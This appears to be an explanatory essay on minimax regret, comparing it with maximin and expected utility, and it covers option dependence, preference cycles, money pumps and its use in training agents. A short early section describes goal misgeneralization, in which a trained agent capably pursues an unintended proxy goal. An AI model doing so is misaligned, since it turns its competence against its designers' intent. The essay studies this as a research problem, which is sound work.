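# Is minimax regret a coherent objective for training aligned agents?

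## Regret and the three rules compared

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions without probabilities. It compares options by the most each could fall short of the best available result, and picks the one for which that amount is smallest. Statisticians developed the rule around 1950 to guide decisions based on uncertain data. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train artificial agents, and some propose it as a way to keep an agent from learning a goal its designers didn't intend.

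Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then take the same moves in almost every training maze, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. Standard training aims for a high average reward, and this mistake barely lowers the average. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses, on average, at most about a thousandth of the reward for a piece of cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training to minimize maximum regret instead. An adversary, a second algorithm, looks for mazes where the mouse earns far less than it could have. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, those are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so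 the mouse trains on more and more of them.

Decision theorists have objected to minimax regret since the 1950s. Its choices can depend on options that nobody takes, its preferences between pairs of options can form cycles, and it judges each option by its worst case. These objections were about a person or a statistician making a decision. It is not obvious which of them still apply when the rule is used to train an agent, and answering that requires exact definitions.

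### Options, states and regret

A *state* is one way the world might be, and the result of an option depends on it. The *option set* A (also called a "menu" or "choice set") is the collection of options available in a given choice. The number u(a, s) represents the result of option a in state s, and is higher for better results. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes a planner who knows A and the list of possible states, but has to choose without knowing which state is the true one.

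Almost everyone agrees that a decision maker should not choose an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to Manski, there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options, so decision theorists have proposed several rules.

The *regret* of an option in a state is the best result that any available option would have given there, minus the result of the option chosen:

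R(a, s) = [max over b in A of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the chosen option is a best one for that state. With this quantity in hand the rules are short to state:

- Maximin: choose the a that maximises [min over s of u(a, s)].
- Minimax regret: choose the a that minimises [max over s of R(a, s)].
- Expected utility: choose the a that maximises [sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)], where p(s) is the probability of state s.

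Maximin selects the option with the best guaranteed result. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each state and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Expected utility, also known as Bayesian choice, requires a probability for every state, but the other two rules do not.

### One table, three choices

This example has two states and three options, X, Y and Z. The best available result is 14 in state 1 (from Z) and 6 in state 2 (from X). An option's regret in each state is the best available result minus the option's own result. The last column uses a probability of 0.8 for state 1.

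| Option | Result in state 1 | Result in state 2 | Worst result | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | **6** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Y | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **3** | 9.6 |
| Z | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **11.2** |

Maximin picks X, which guarantees 6. Minimax regret picks Y, because Y is never more than 3 below the best option, while X can be 8 below it and Z can be 6 below it. Expected utility picks Z. No option is a plain mistake, since in any pair, each does better than the other in one of the two states.

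A Bayesian maximizes expected utility, so the choice depends on the probability of state 1: X below 2/7, Y between 2/7 and 4/7, and Z above 4/7. Someone who chooses Y by minimax regret therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian whose probability is between 2/7 and 4/7, but without specifying a probability.

A Bayesian could minimize expected regret instead of maximizing expected utility and would choose the same options, so considering regret is not enough to explain why the minimax-regret chooser disagrees with the Bayesian. At a probability of 0.8, the expected regrets are 6.4 for X, 2.8 for Y and 1.2 for Z, so Z is again the best choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives the general reason. The average of the best available results is the same whichever option one picks, so the option with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected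 regret. Minimax regret differs from expected utility because it uses a maximum instead of an average, and from maximin because it subtracts each result from the best one available.

Maximin needs only the order of the results, but regret is found by subtraction, so the sizes of the differences between results must also be meaningful. If Z's result in state 1 changes from 14 to 25, the order of all the results in the table stays the same, but the largest regrets become 19 for X, 14 for Y and 6 for Z. Minimax regret now picks Z, while maximin stays with X. Expected utility also needs meaningful differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to get them, which is to ask about lotteries. If a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a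 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up that traveller's scale. Minimax regret can use this scale without contradiction, because the chances in the lottery are known and those of the states are not, though it is a little odd for a rule for choosing without probabilities to take its scale from choices made with them.

Randomising can also lower the largest expected regret. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a bet at even odds for a stake of 1. Taking the bet brings a regret of 1 if it loses, and refusing it brings a regret of 1 if it would have won. Tossing a fair coin brings an expected regret of 1/2 either way, so the coin toss is the minimax regret choice. In the table above, taking Y with probability 6/7 and Z with probability 1/7 lowers the largest expected regret from 3, for Y alone, to about 2.57. A Bayesian never gains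 from such mixing, since an average of expected utilities cannot exceed the highest one.

### Where the rules come from, and what "regret" does not mean

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions from data, which he collected in a 1950 treatise. He judged procedures by their worst result, which is the maximin rule. The regret version is usually attributed to Leonard Savage's 1951 article, though Halpern and Leung (2013) also credit Niehans in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*.

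Savage was modest about his part in minimax regret. He had thought the idea was Wald's until Wald told him otherwise. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best available result is zero in every state, so regret is the result with its sign reversed, and minimax regret coincides with maximin. But Savage thought the difference between the rules was important. He held that maximin was untenable for statistics and called it "ultrapessimistic", a word Parmigiani (1992) quotes from him in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*.

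Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret" because he thought "regret" was charged with emotion and feared that readers would suppose the chooser always finds out afterwards what they missed. R(a, s) is a difference between two numbers, and its definition does not require anyone to learn the state or feel sorry. "Loss" has also caused confusion, because Wald had already used it for a result with its sign reversed. Lim and Park follow Wald's usage, so their "minimax loss" is maximin.

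In 1982 several economists, among them Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people anticipate the regret they may feel and that this affects their choices. Their regret theory describes how people behave and averages over outcomes by their probability, whereas minimax regret is a rule for how to choose and uses no probabilities.

Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made in repeated rounds, uses "regret" for yet another quantity. Cumulative regret is the gap between a learner's total reward over all rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned. When an algorithm has low cumulative regret, its average reward per round approaches that of the best fixed action over time. Minimax regret involves no repeated rounds and compares options across possible states, only one of which is true.

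### From decisions to training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of them. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A *level* is one fully specified training or test environment, such as a single maze with its walls, its cheese and the mouse's starting square. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects on a level, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. If the cheese gives a reward of 1, and each step taken to reach it multiplies that reward by 0.99, a mouse that takes 20 steps has a return of about 0.82 and one that takes 60 has a return of about 0.55.

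In decision-theoretic terms, policies are the options, levels are the states, and returns are the results. (Reinforcement-learning papers also use "state" to mean the momentary situation inside a level, such as the square where the mouse stands.) The regret of a policy on a level is the highest return that any policy could collect there, minus that policy's return. On a maze where the cheese is 20 steps away, the wandering mouse has a regret of about 0.27, and a mouse that runs to the wrong corner and stays there has 0.82. Because the actions or the maze itself can involve chance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with expected returns and speak of minimax *expected* regret. The expectation is only over chance within a level, and the levels themselves get no fixed probabilities.

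In this literature, a goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns rewards to what happens. A *proxy goal*, such as "go to the corner", is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training but very different behaviour in some new situations. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including one with a maze-running mouse.

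The word "capable" in that definition excludes failures of capability, such as a mouse bumping into walls in an unfamiliar maze. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise with two probability models of behaviour, one for agents that optimise some reward and one for policies picked without regard to any reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour is more probable under the first model. On this account, a network has a goal if a goal explains its behaviour well. Several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end of a level might be "moving right" or "moving to the tall wall", and it took further experiments to favour the first description.

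Langosco and colleagues think the misdirected agent is more dangerous than the incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while the incompetent one only causes harm by accident. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a biased model of what is rewarding. Better predictions of the results of its actions could make this agent more dangerous, since it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

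### Two senses of "coherent"

People who call an objective coherent, or deny that it is, may have either of two properties in mind.

*Coherence within a problem* means that the objective is well defined and has a solution once the options, states and results are fixed. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, seems to use the word in roughly this way when he says that reasonable decision criteria yield "coherent approaches" to policy choice. Minimax regret has this property under mild conditions. Halpern and Leung assume that the results in an option set have an upper limit, because otherwise regret can be infinite. If the options pay 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, each has infinite regret, so the rule ranks them all equally. An upper limit alone does not guarantee a solution. If the options pay 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every regret is finite, but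 for every option there is another with less regret. Expected utility has the same problem, since it has no best option in either case. Savage notes that at least one solution exists when there are finitely many states and the chooser may mix finitely many basic options at random. A solution also exists in the maze model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The model has finitely many levels, positions and actions, and discounting keeps returns finite, so some policy attains the smallest possible maximum regret, although a training algorithm may not find it.

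*Coherence across problems* is a stronger requirement: the choices an objective makes from different option sets, and at different times, must fit together. This is closer to what philosophers usually mean by coherence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents decision theory as a theory of how beliefs, desires and other attitudes cohere. Choices from different option sets fit together if they all follow a single ranking, and adding or removing an option doesn't change the order of the rest. Minimax regret fails this test, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, while the maximin-style rule for a chooser with a range of probabilities passes. Choices at different times fit together if a plan that was best before some information arrived is still worth carrying out afterwards. Lim and Park point out that Bayesian plans have this property, and show that someone who fixed a plan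 by minimax regret may reasonably want to abandon it once the data are in.

How much such failures matter is open to dispute. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without considering the aims, values or norms behind them. For example, a dinner guest might decline the last apple in a bowl out of politeness but take one if there were two. A similar shift under minimax regret would need a comparable explanation, and the obvious candidate is that the chooser wants to stay close to the best available result, whatever the options are.

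Designers fix the policies and levels before a training run, so minimax regret only has to be coherent within that one problem to give the run a target. However, enlarging the network or giving the agent a new action changes the set of available policies, and a policy that nobody ends up using can then change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret.

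## Why the choice depends on which options are available

Someone who prefers one option to another should not reverse that preference when a third option, which they do not choose, becomes available. Minimax regret violates this requirement, which decision theorists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

### The condition

The condition has one version for choices and another for rankings. The choice version requires that someone who picks an option from a large set also picks it from any smaller set that still contains it. The economist Amartya Sen named this version condition alpha. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, states the contrapositive, that an agent who would not choose an option from a small set should not choose it from a larger one.

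Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. One of these axioms, *row adjunction*, says that in a table with one row per option, adding a row should not change the ranking of the existing rows.

Expected utility and maximin satisfy both versions, because each scores an option only by its own results. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best available result, so adding or removing other options can change an option's score under minimax regret.

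### A third option that reverses the choice

Suppose option A gives 5 in both states, while option B gives 8 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Later, a third option, C, becomes available. It gives 12 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

| Option | Result in state 1 | Result in state 2 | Regrets without C | Largest | Regrets with C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 and 0 | **3** | 7 and 0 | 7 |
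| B | 8 | 1 | 0 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | **4** |
| C | 12 | 0 | – | – | 0 and 5 | 5 |

With only A and B available, minimax regret picks A. Adding C raises the best available result in state 1 from 8 to 12, which adds 4 to the regret of both A and B in that state. A's largest regret rises to 7, while B's stays at 4 because its regret in state 1 only rises from 0 to 4. The rule now picks B instead of A, even though it doesn't pick C.

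Whether or not C is available, moving from A to B gains 3 in state 1 and loses 4 in state 2. Minimax regret selects A when the only options are A and B, but selects B when C is added. Maximin selects A in both cases. A Bayesian ranks B above A if the probability of state 1 is more than 4/7, with or without C.

Adding C also leaves the chooser worse off by the rule's own measure. The smallest achievable maximum regret rises from 3 to 4, even though A and B are still available and give the same results as before.

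A chooser who has some idea of the probabilities can run into the same problem. *Choice Structures in Games* describes a player, Ida, who thinks her opponent will play a certain action with probability between 0.25 and 1. She minimizes her largest expected regret over that range. She has four actions, u, m, c and d, and is indifferent between u, m and c. If u becomes unavailable, m and c are no longer tied and she chooses c. No single ranking of the four actions can produce both choices, so theorists have to describe a regret minimizer with a *choice function*, which lists what the chooser picks from each option set.

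### Allowing random choice

The chooser in the A, B, C example had to pick one option outright. If the chooser may randomise, B is no longer a good choice when all three options are available, because tossing a fair coin between A and C gives a better average in both states. The coin toss averages 8.5 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. The minimax regret choice is then to take A with probability 5/12 and C with probability 7/12.

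For the same reason, no Bayesian would choose B from the three. B beats A only if the probability of state 1 is above 4/7, and it beats C only if that probability is below 1/5. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a similar example with three options and three scenarios, where no set of weights on the scenarios leads to the minimax choice. They use it against the claim that a minimax rule, since it treats all scenarios alike, will behave much like an equally weighted average.

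Unchosen options can matter even when random choice is allowed, as another example shows. Suppose D gives 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and E gives 8 in both. If the chooser takes D with probability q and E otherwise, the expected regret is 8q in state 1 and 2 − 2q in state 2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = 0.2. The minimax regret choice is therefore 20% D and 80% E, with an expected regret of 1.6 in either state.

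Adding F, which gives 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, raises the best result in state 1 from 8 to 9, so the expected regret there becomes 1 + 8q. The expected regrets in the two states are now equal at q = 0.1, so the minimax regret choice becomes 10% D and 90% E, with an expected regret of 1.8.

The chooser gives F itself zero probability. If it took F with a positive probability r, then 0.2 times the regret in state 1 plus 0.8 times the regret in state 2 would be 1.8 + 6.2r, so at least one of the regrets would be above 1.8. If F gave 10 in state 1 instead of 9, the chooser would stop choosing D altogether and still not choose F.

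Lim and Park describe a connection with Bayesian choice that helps to explain this. The *worst-case prior* is the set of probabilities over states that makes the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. Where such a prior exists and random choice is allowed, a minimax regret choice is also a best choice for a Bayesian who holds that prior. But a Bayesian uses the same probabilities in every problem, while the worst-case prior depends on which options are available. It gives state 1 a probability of 4/7 when only A and B are available, and 5/12 when C is added.

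In the D, E, F example, the worst-case prior stays at 0.2 for state 1. A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between D, E and every mixture of them, so the prior doesn't determine which mixture to choose. Minimax regret selects the mixture that makes the regrets in the two states equal, and F affects the choice through those regrets.

### Chernoff's objection and Manski's reply

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in a 1954 article, *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*. He described a chooser who picks the third of four strategies, but would pick the second if the fourth became unavailable. He considered this a very serious fault because he felt that, under a reasonable rule, an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. He did not explain why he felt this. Manski quotes the passage in full and remarks that it is the whole of Chernoff's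 argument.

Still, the condition has had supporters. Manski names the economist Ken Binmore as a modern theorist who shares Chernoff's view. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reports that Binmore took the axioms in his book *Rational Decisions* from Milnor, and that the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951 credited his own axioms to an earlier discussion paper by Chernoff. Manski finds little argument for consistency in Savage's work either. Savage admitted in 1954 that he could not say much about why or when people should want their choices to be consistent.

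Manski does not consider consistency across option sets a virtue in itself. In his 2008 paper he proposes a principle he calls "respect for actuality", under which advice should help the decision maker in the choice they actually face. His example is a farmer who wants to make a profit and can plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. What the farmer would have done with a different list of crops has no effect on that profit. In *Actualist rationality* (2011), Manski argues that a violation of independence matters only through its effect on the decision maker's welfare.

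He then points out that if the minimax regret choice is unique, the violation never leads to a *dominated* choice, meaning one that another option at least matches in every state and beats in some. If some option dominated the minimax regret choice, its regret would be no larger in any state, so its largest regret would be no larger either, and the minimax regret choice would not be unique. If several options tie, some may be dominated, but normally at least one is not.

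This defence doesn't favour minimax regret over its rivals, because a unique maximin or Bayesian choice is also undominated, as Manski himself notes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. It also depends on which options are available. B is undominated when the alternatives are A and C, but a coin toss between A and C beats it in both states. The guarantee rules B out only if the coin toss is also an option.

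More importantly, someone who picked A on weekdays and B at weekends would pass the same test, because A and B are both undominated with or without C. Manski would accept this, since he regards any undominated choice as rational and declines to tell the farmer which rule to use. His reply shows that a chooser who moves from A to B has made no clear mistake, but it doesn't explain why C should be a reason to move.

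### Whether the added option carries information

A new option can reasonably change a choice among the existing ones if it gives the chooser information. For example, a farmer who notices that the seed merchant has begun to stock a crop that thrives only in wet years may conclude that the merchant expects rain. A Bayesian farmer would then raise the probability of a wet year, and might switch from corn to soy without buying the new seed. This doesn't really violate independence, because the farmer's information has changed along with the option set. But it can't justify minimax regret in the A, B, C example, because the rule uses no probabilities and moves from A to B even if the chooser knows that C became available by accident.

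C does show what someone who knew the state could have achieved. Manski interprets maximum regret as a measure of how much not knowing the true state harms the decision. Without C, a chooser about to take A would gain 3 from learning that state 1 was true. With C available, the chooser would gain 7. This difference can't be seen from A's results alone, and it matters if the aim is to stay close to what an informed person would get. A planner may well have that aim if superiors will later compare the outcome with the best alternative.

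If the aim is only to get good results, the information is irrelevant. In state 1 the chooser receives 5 from A and 8 from B, whatever C would have given. So the reply succeeds only if closeness to the best available result is worth pursuing for its own sake, not just as a proxy for good results.

It is also odd that regret compares each option with an ideal that may not itself be an option. With all three options available, the best results are 12 in state 1 (from C) and 5 in state 2 (from A), and no option gives both, as Manski's 2008 paper acknowledges. Computing regret requires assembling an ideal from the best result in each state, whereas dominance and expected utility need only the results of each option taken as a whole. Manski doesn't count this against minimax regret, since the ideal is still built from results that are available in the actual choice.

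### Added options that change nothing

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*. An option is never strictly optimal if, in every state, some other available option is at least as good. Adding such an option doesn't change the best available result in any state, so the regrets of the existing options stay the same. The choice can change only to the new option.

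Minimax regret can pick an option that is not the best in any state. For example, if we add to A and B an option that gives 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, its regret is 1 in each state, so minimax regret picks it. The largest regrets of A and B are still 3 and 4, so A still ranks above B. C could reverse that ranking only because it was better than both A and B in state 1.

The condition is one of the axioms that single out minimax regret in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011). It goes back at least to *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008), which models choosers who anticipate regret. Another of Stoye's axioms, as Anderson and Zachary describe it, applies when no option's result depends on the state. In that case, a new option changes the decision only if the chooser takes it. Violations of independence therefore appear only where the state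 matters. Stoye treats these violations as the behavioural sign that a chooser perceives *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty to which the chooser can't attach definite probabilities.

Lim and Park go further in their version of minimax regret, which is for choosers who have probabilities for the data they will see but not for the underlying state. They require full independence among options whose results depend only on the data.

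The weaker condition protects a minimax-regret chooser from the *decoy effect*, a familiar sales trick in which adding an inferior option makes an existing one more popular. In an experiment described in *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018), 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6. When another 115 people were also offered an unattractive pen, only 2% took it, but 46% chose the good pen. A decoy is worse than one of the existing options in every respect, so it is never strictly optimal and cannot affect a choice made by minimax regret.

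Gulko and Leung propose a rule, maximin safety, that does respond to decoys. It measures how far each option is above the worst available result in each state, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. In their example, a travel camera gives 4 in each of two states, and a sports camera gives 2 in one and 6 in the other. Minimax regret ranks them equally because each has a largest regret of 2. Maximin safety does too, because each is the worst camera in one state. If the shop adds an obsolete camera that gives 3 in both states, the travel camera is never the worst, so maximin safety picks it, while minimax regret still ranks the travel and sports cameras equally.

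### How widespread the violations are

Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly better than all the others in at least one state, we can always make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed new option.

The new option should be much better than the favoured one in a scenario where the favoured one beats the other old options, and very bad in all other scenarios. Every old option then has a large regret in the chosen scenario, but the favoured option's is the smallest. The new option does so badly elsewhere that its own largest regret is bigger still. Adding C leads minimax regret to choose B in this way, because C is 4 better than B in state 1 and 5 worse than A in state 2.

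In the earlier comparison of the three rules, option X gives 6 in both states, Y gives 11 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and Z gives 14 and 0. Minimax regret picks Y from these three. If a fourth option gives 5 in state 1 and 14 in state 2, the rule picks X. If the fourth option gives 20 and −1 instead, the rule picks Z. In both cases, adding the fourth option changes which of the original three is picked, even though the fourth option itself is not.

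Anderson and Zachary also prove that the problem extends beyond rules that use the maximum regret. Suppose a rule ranks at least three options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls as a regret rises. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

Making a third option better in one scenario can raise the other two options' regrets in that scenario by the same amount. Independence requires the order of those two options to stay the same after every such shift, in every scenario. Only functions that compare options by a weighted sum of their regrets meet this requirement, and the weights can serve as probabilities. Minimizing the sum of squared regrets, for example, would also violate independence. Someone who wants regret to affect the choice therefore has to give up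 independence.

These results show what can happen in some decision problems, but not how often it happens. In a particular decision, the new options may not be strictly best in any state, or may not be good enough in any state to change the choice.

### How a bidder could exploit the rule

Manski's farmer has no reason to care about other lists of crops, but a public planner does if firms submit the options, because each firm can then influence which options are on the list. National Grid ESO, the British electricity system operator, has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which network reinforcement projects to start. A clear-cut procedure without subjective probabilities appeals to public bodies partly because it avoids any suggestion of favouritism, but it also lets a firm work out in advance how a new submission would affect the result.

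Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios and three projects, here called P, Q and R. The planner can select any combination of projects, and their savings add up. In the three scenarios, P saves 1, 1 and −1 (a negative saving is a cost), Q saves −1, 2 and 2, and R saves 0, −3 and 2.

| Selection | Savings in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
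|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| P | 1, 1, −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | −1, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** |
| P and Q | 0, 3, 1 | **1** | 3 |
| R | 0, −3, 2 | – | 6 |
| P and R | 1, −2, 1 | – | 5 |
| Q and R | −1, −1, 4 | – | 4 |
| P, Q and R | 0, 0, 3 | – | 3 |

The planner builds both P and Q if R is not a candidate, but only Q if R is. R raises the best achievable saving in scenario 3, where P loses money, from 2 to 4. A competitor who wanted to keep P out could therefore submit R and never have to build it. A firm that owned both P and R would do better to withdraw R.

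For the scheme to work, the bidder needs a project that looks excellent in one scenario and poor enough in others that the planner won't select it. An obviously inferior project would have no effect, because it would not be part of the best selection in any scenario. The planner also has to believe the figures, but because the project never goes ahead, nobody will find out whether it would have delivered the promised savings. Anderson and Zachary present this as an opportunity for manipulation and do not accuse any firm of having used it.

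One proposal is to measure regret from the median result in each scenario instead of the best. A single extreme result can move the maximum or the mean arbitrarily far, but it has much less effect on the median.

Median regret only partly solves this problem. When there are few options, adding one can still shift the median, and in the A, B, C example, using median regret also changes the choice from A to B. For independent projects like P, Q and R, the savings of the possible selections lie symmetrically around a midpoint, so the median equals the mean. Anderson and Zachary describe a case of this kind where the planner builds nothing if three projects are candidates, but builds two of them if the third is no longer available.

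A stricter remedy is to fix the standard of comparison before seeing any bids. Gulko and Leung point out that maximin, minimax regret and maximin safety all subtract a reference value from each result and then look at the worst case. That value is zero for maximin, the best available result for minimax regret, and the worst available result for maximin safety. If a planner set the reference values in advance, for instance from an engineering estimate of the cheapest possible system in each scenario, a new bid could not change the other bids' scores. In training, the counterpart is to measure regret against a fixed class of policies. The choice would satisfy independence, but it would depend on the estimates. Setting the reference value too high in one scenario increases every option's regret there, which gives that scenario more influence over the decision.

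## Cycles of preference and choices made over time

Minimax regret never produces a cycle of preferences within a single option set, because it ranks the options by one number, each option's largest regret. But that number can change with the option set, so when someone compares options two at a time, the same option can have a different largest regret in each pair. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios in which these pairwise choices form a cycle.

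### A cycle of three options

A simple case uses three new options. In states 1, 2 and 3, A gives 3, 2 and 0, B gives 0, 3 and 2, and C gives 2, 0 and 3.

| Offer | Regrets of the first option | Regrets of the second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 0 | A |
| B or C | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 0 | B |
| C or A | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | C |

In every pair, one option has a maximum regret of 2 and the other has 3, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When all three are available, the best result in every state is 3, and each option falls 3 short of it in one state, so they tie.

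With only two options, the largest regret of one is the other's largest lead over it. A beats B because it leads by 3 in state 1, B beats C because it leads by 3 in state 2, and C beats A because it leads by 3 in state 3. Each comparison depends on a different state. A Bayesian uses the same state probabilities in every comparison, which rules out a cycle. With equal probabilities, for instance, all three options have an expected utility of 5/3.

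A cycle needs at least three states. Suppose there are only two, and option A does better than option B by 4 in state 1 but worse by 3 in state 2. Minimax regret picks A, because A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 4. A also has the higher total across the two states. With two states, pairwise choices always follow these totals, and ranking options by total cannot produce a cycle.

### The money pump

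A *money pump* is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one, ending up with what they started with but less money. Suppose the results above are sums of money and the chooser holds C. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a fee of 0.25. Counting the fee, the largest regret is 2.25 for swapping and 2.75 for keeping C, so the chooser swaps. The trader then offers A for B, and finally C for A, at the same fee each time. Earlier fees lower the results of both options equally and don't affect the regrets, so the chooser accepts these offers too. After three swaps the chooser holds C again and has lost 0.75. Any fee below 0.5 would work.

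This is worse than changing one's choice when a third option appears. Manski defended minimax regret on the ground that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. That holds for each of the three swaps, but not for the series. Together, the swaps give 1.25, −0.75 and 2.25 in the three states, which is 0.75 less in every state than the 2, 0 and 3 from doing nothing.

In this version of the pump, the offers come in pairs, the chooser recomputes regret for each pair, and the chooser doesn't look ahead.

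If the trader offers A and B at the same time, again for a fee of 0.25, the largest regrets are 2.75 for keeping C, 3 for taking B and 3.25 for taking A. So the chooser keeps C, but this is little protection in practice because the trader decides what to offer.

The chooser could also measure every option against the best of all three, even when only two are on offer. That standard is 3 in each state, so C's largest regret is 3 and B's, after the fee, is 3.25, and the chooser refuses the first swap. Under any fixed standard, each option keeps the same score, so a series of swaps that improves the score at every step cannot return to the original option.

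Looking ahead helps in some cases. Suppose the chooser knows the trader's scheme and that the trader will leave after a refusal. Someone who holds A will swap it for C, so accepting A at the second offer leads to C with three fees paid. That outcome has a maximum regret of 3.5, compared with 1.5 for keeping B with one fee paid, so the chooser will refuse A. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping C and swapping it for B at a fee of 0.25. The chooser takes B, pays one fee and stops.

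But suppose the trader makes three offers whatever happens, each time proposing the option that beats the one the chooser holds. The chooser will accept the last offer. At the second offer, accepting moves the chooser two steps round the cycle in total, while refusing moves it one step. The option two steps along beats the option one step along, so the chooser will accept that offer too. At the first offer, accepting leads to C less 0.75 and refusing leads to A less 0.5. C beats A even after the extra fee, so the chooser accepts and knowingly loses 0.75. Keeping C without paying would be better in every state, but the chooser can't count on refusing the later offers.

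Allowing random choice removes the strict preferences. Between A and B, the chooser minimizes its maximum expected regret, at 1.2, by taking A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The other two pairs give the same 60/40 mix. With the fee, the chooser accepts each offer with probability 0.55 and pays about 0.14 per offer on average. This slows the money pump, but a trader who keeps making offers can still take any amount.

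### Plans that the chooser later abandons

Minimax regret can also cause trouble without a trader. Many decisions are made in stages, and each step rules out some of the plans that were possible at the start. A chooser is *dynamically inconsistent* if they pick a plan and later prefer to depart from it, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened since.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The table uses numbers that fit the paper's conditions. Each day of play is worth 4. If the exam is hard, she gains 10 by studying on both days and loses 7 by not studying at all.

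| Plan | Result if easy | Result if hard | Largest regret on day 1 | Largest regret on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 10 | 8 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | **6** | 4 |
| Play on both days | 8 | 1 | 9 | **3** |

On the first day she decides to play and then study. By the second morning she can no longer study on both days, so the best available result for a hard exam has fallen from 10 to 4. Playing again now has the smaller maximum regret, so she plays, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination, which is hard to explain with the usual decision rules when no new information arrives.

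The student would keep to her plan if she went on comparing her options with the one she gave up, because the largest regrets would still be 6 for studying and 9 for playing. Halpern and Leung prove more generally that if the set of plans used for comparison stays the same and the chooser learns nothing new, a plan that was best at the start remains best for as long as it is available. This is because each plan's score stays the same when other plans become unavailable.

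They also show that a chooser who ignores *forgone options*, meaning plans that earlier steps have ruled out, can't always avoid reversals. They describe two problems that are identical after the first move but differ in what the chooser could have done instead of making it. The best initial plan is to turn right after that move in one problem and left in the other. Someone who looks only at what is still possible will turn the same way in both, and so will break the plan in one of them.

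### Whether forgone options should count

*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) takes the opposite approach. Its choosers compare an option only with those still available. Economists use the term *consequentialism* for the general principle that only consequences that are still possible should matter.

In one of his examples, an investor holds a share and can sell it at once for a payoff of 0, after the first price change, or after the second. The price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise, it goes up by 14 or down by 4, and after a fall, it goes up by 11 or down by 9. The minimax regret plan is to hold the share at first, then keep it after a rise or sell it after a fall. The plan's largest regret is 11.

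Suppose the price falls. Selling now gives −7, and holding gives 4 or −16. The largest regret is 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so the investor holds, contrary to the plan. At the start, the possible loss of 16 looked worse because the investor could have avoided any loss by selling at once. If the investor still counted that option, the largest regret for holding would be 16, and selling would still be better.

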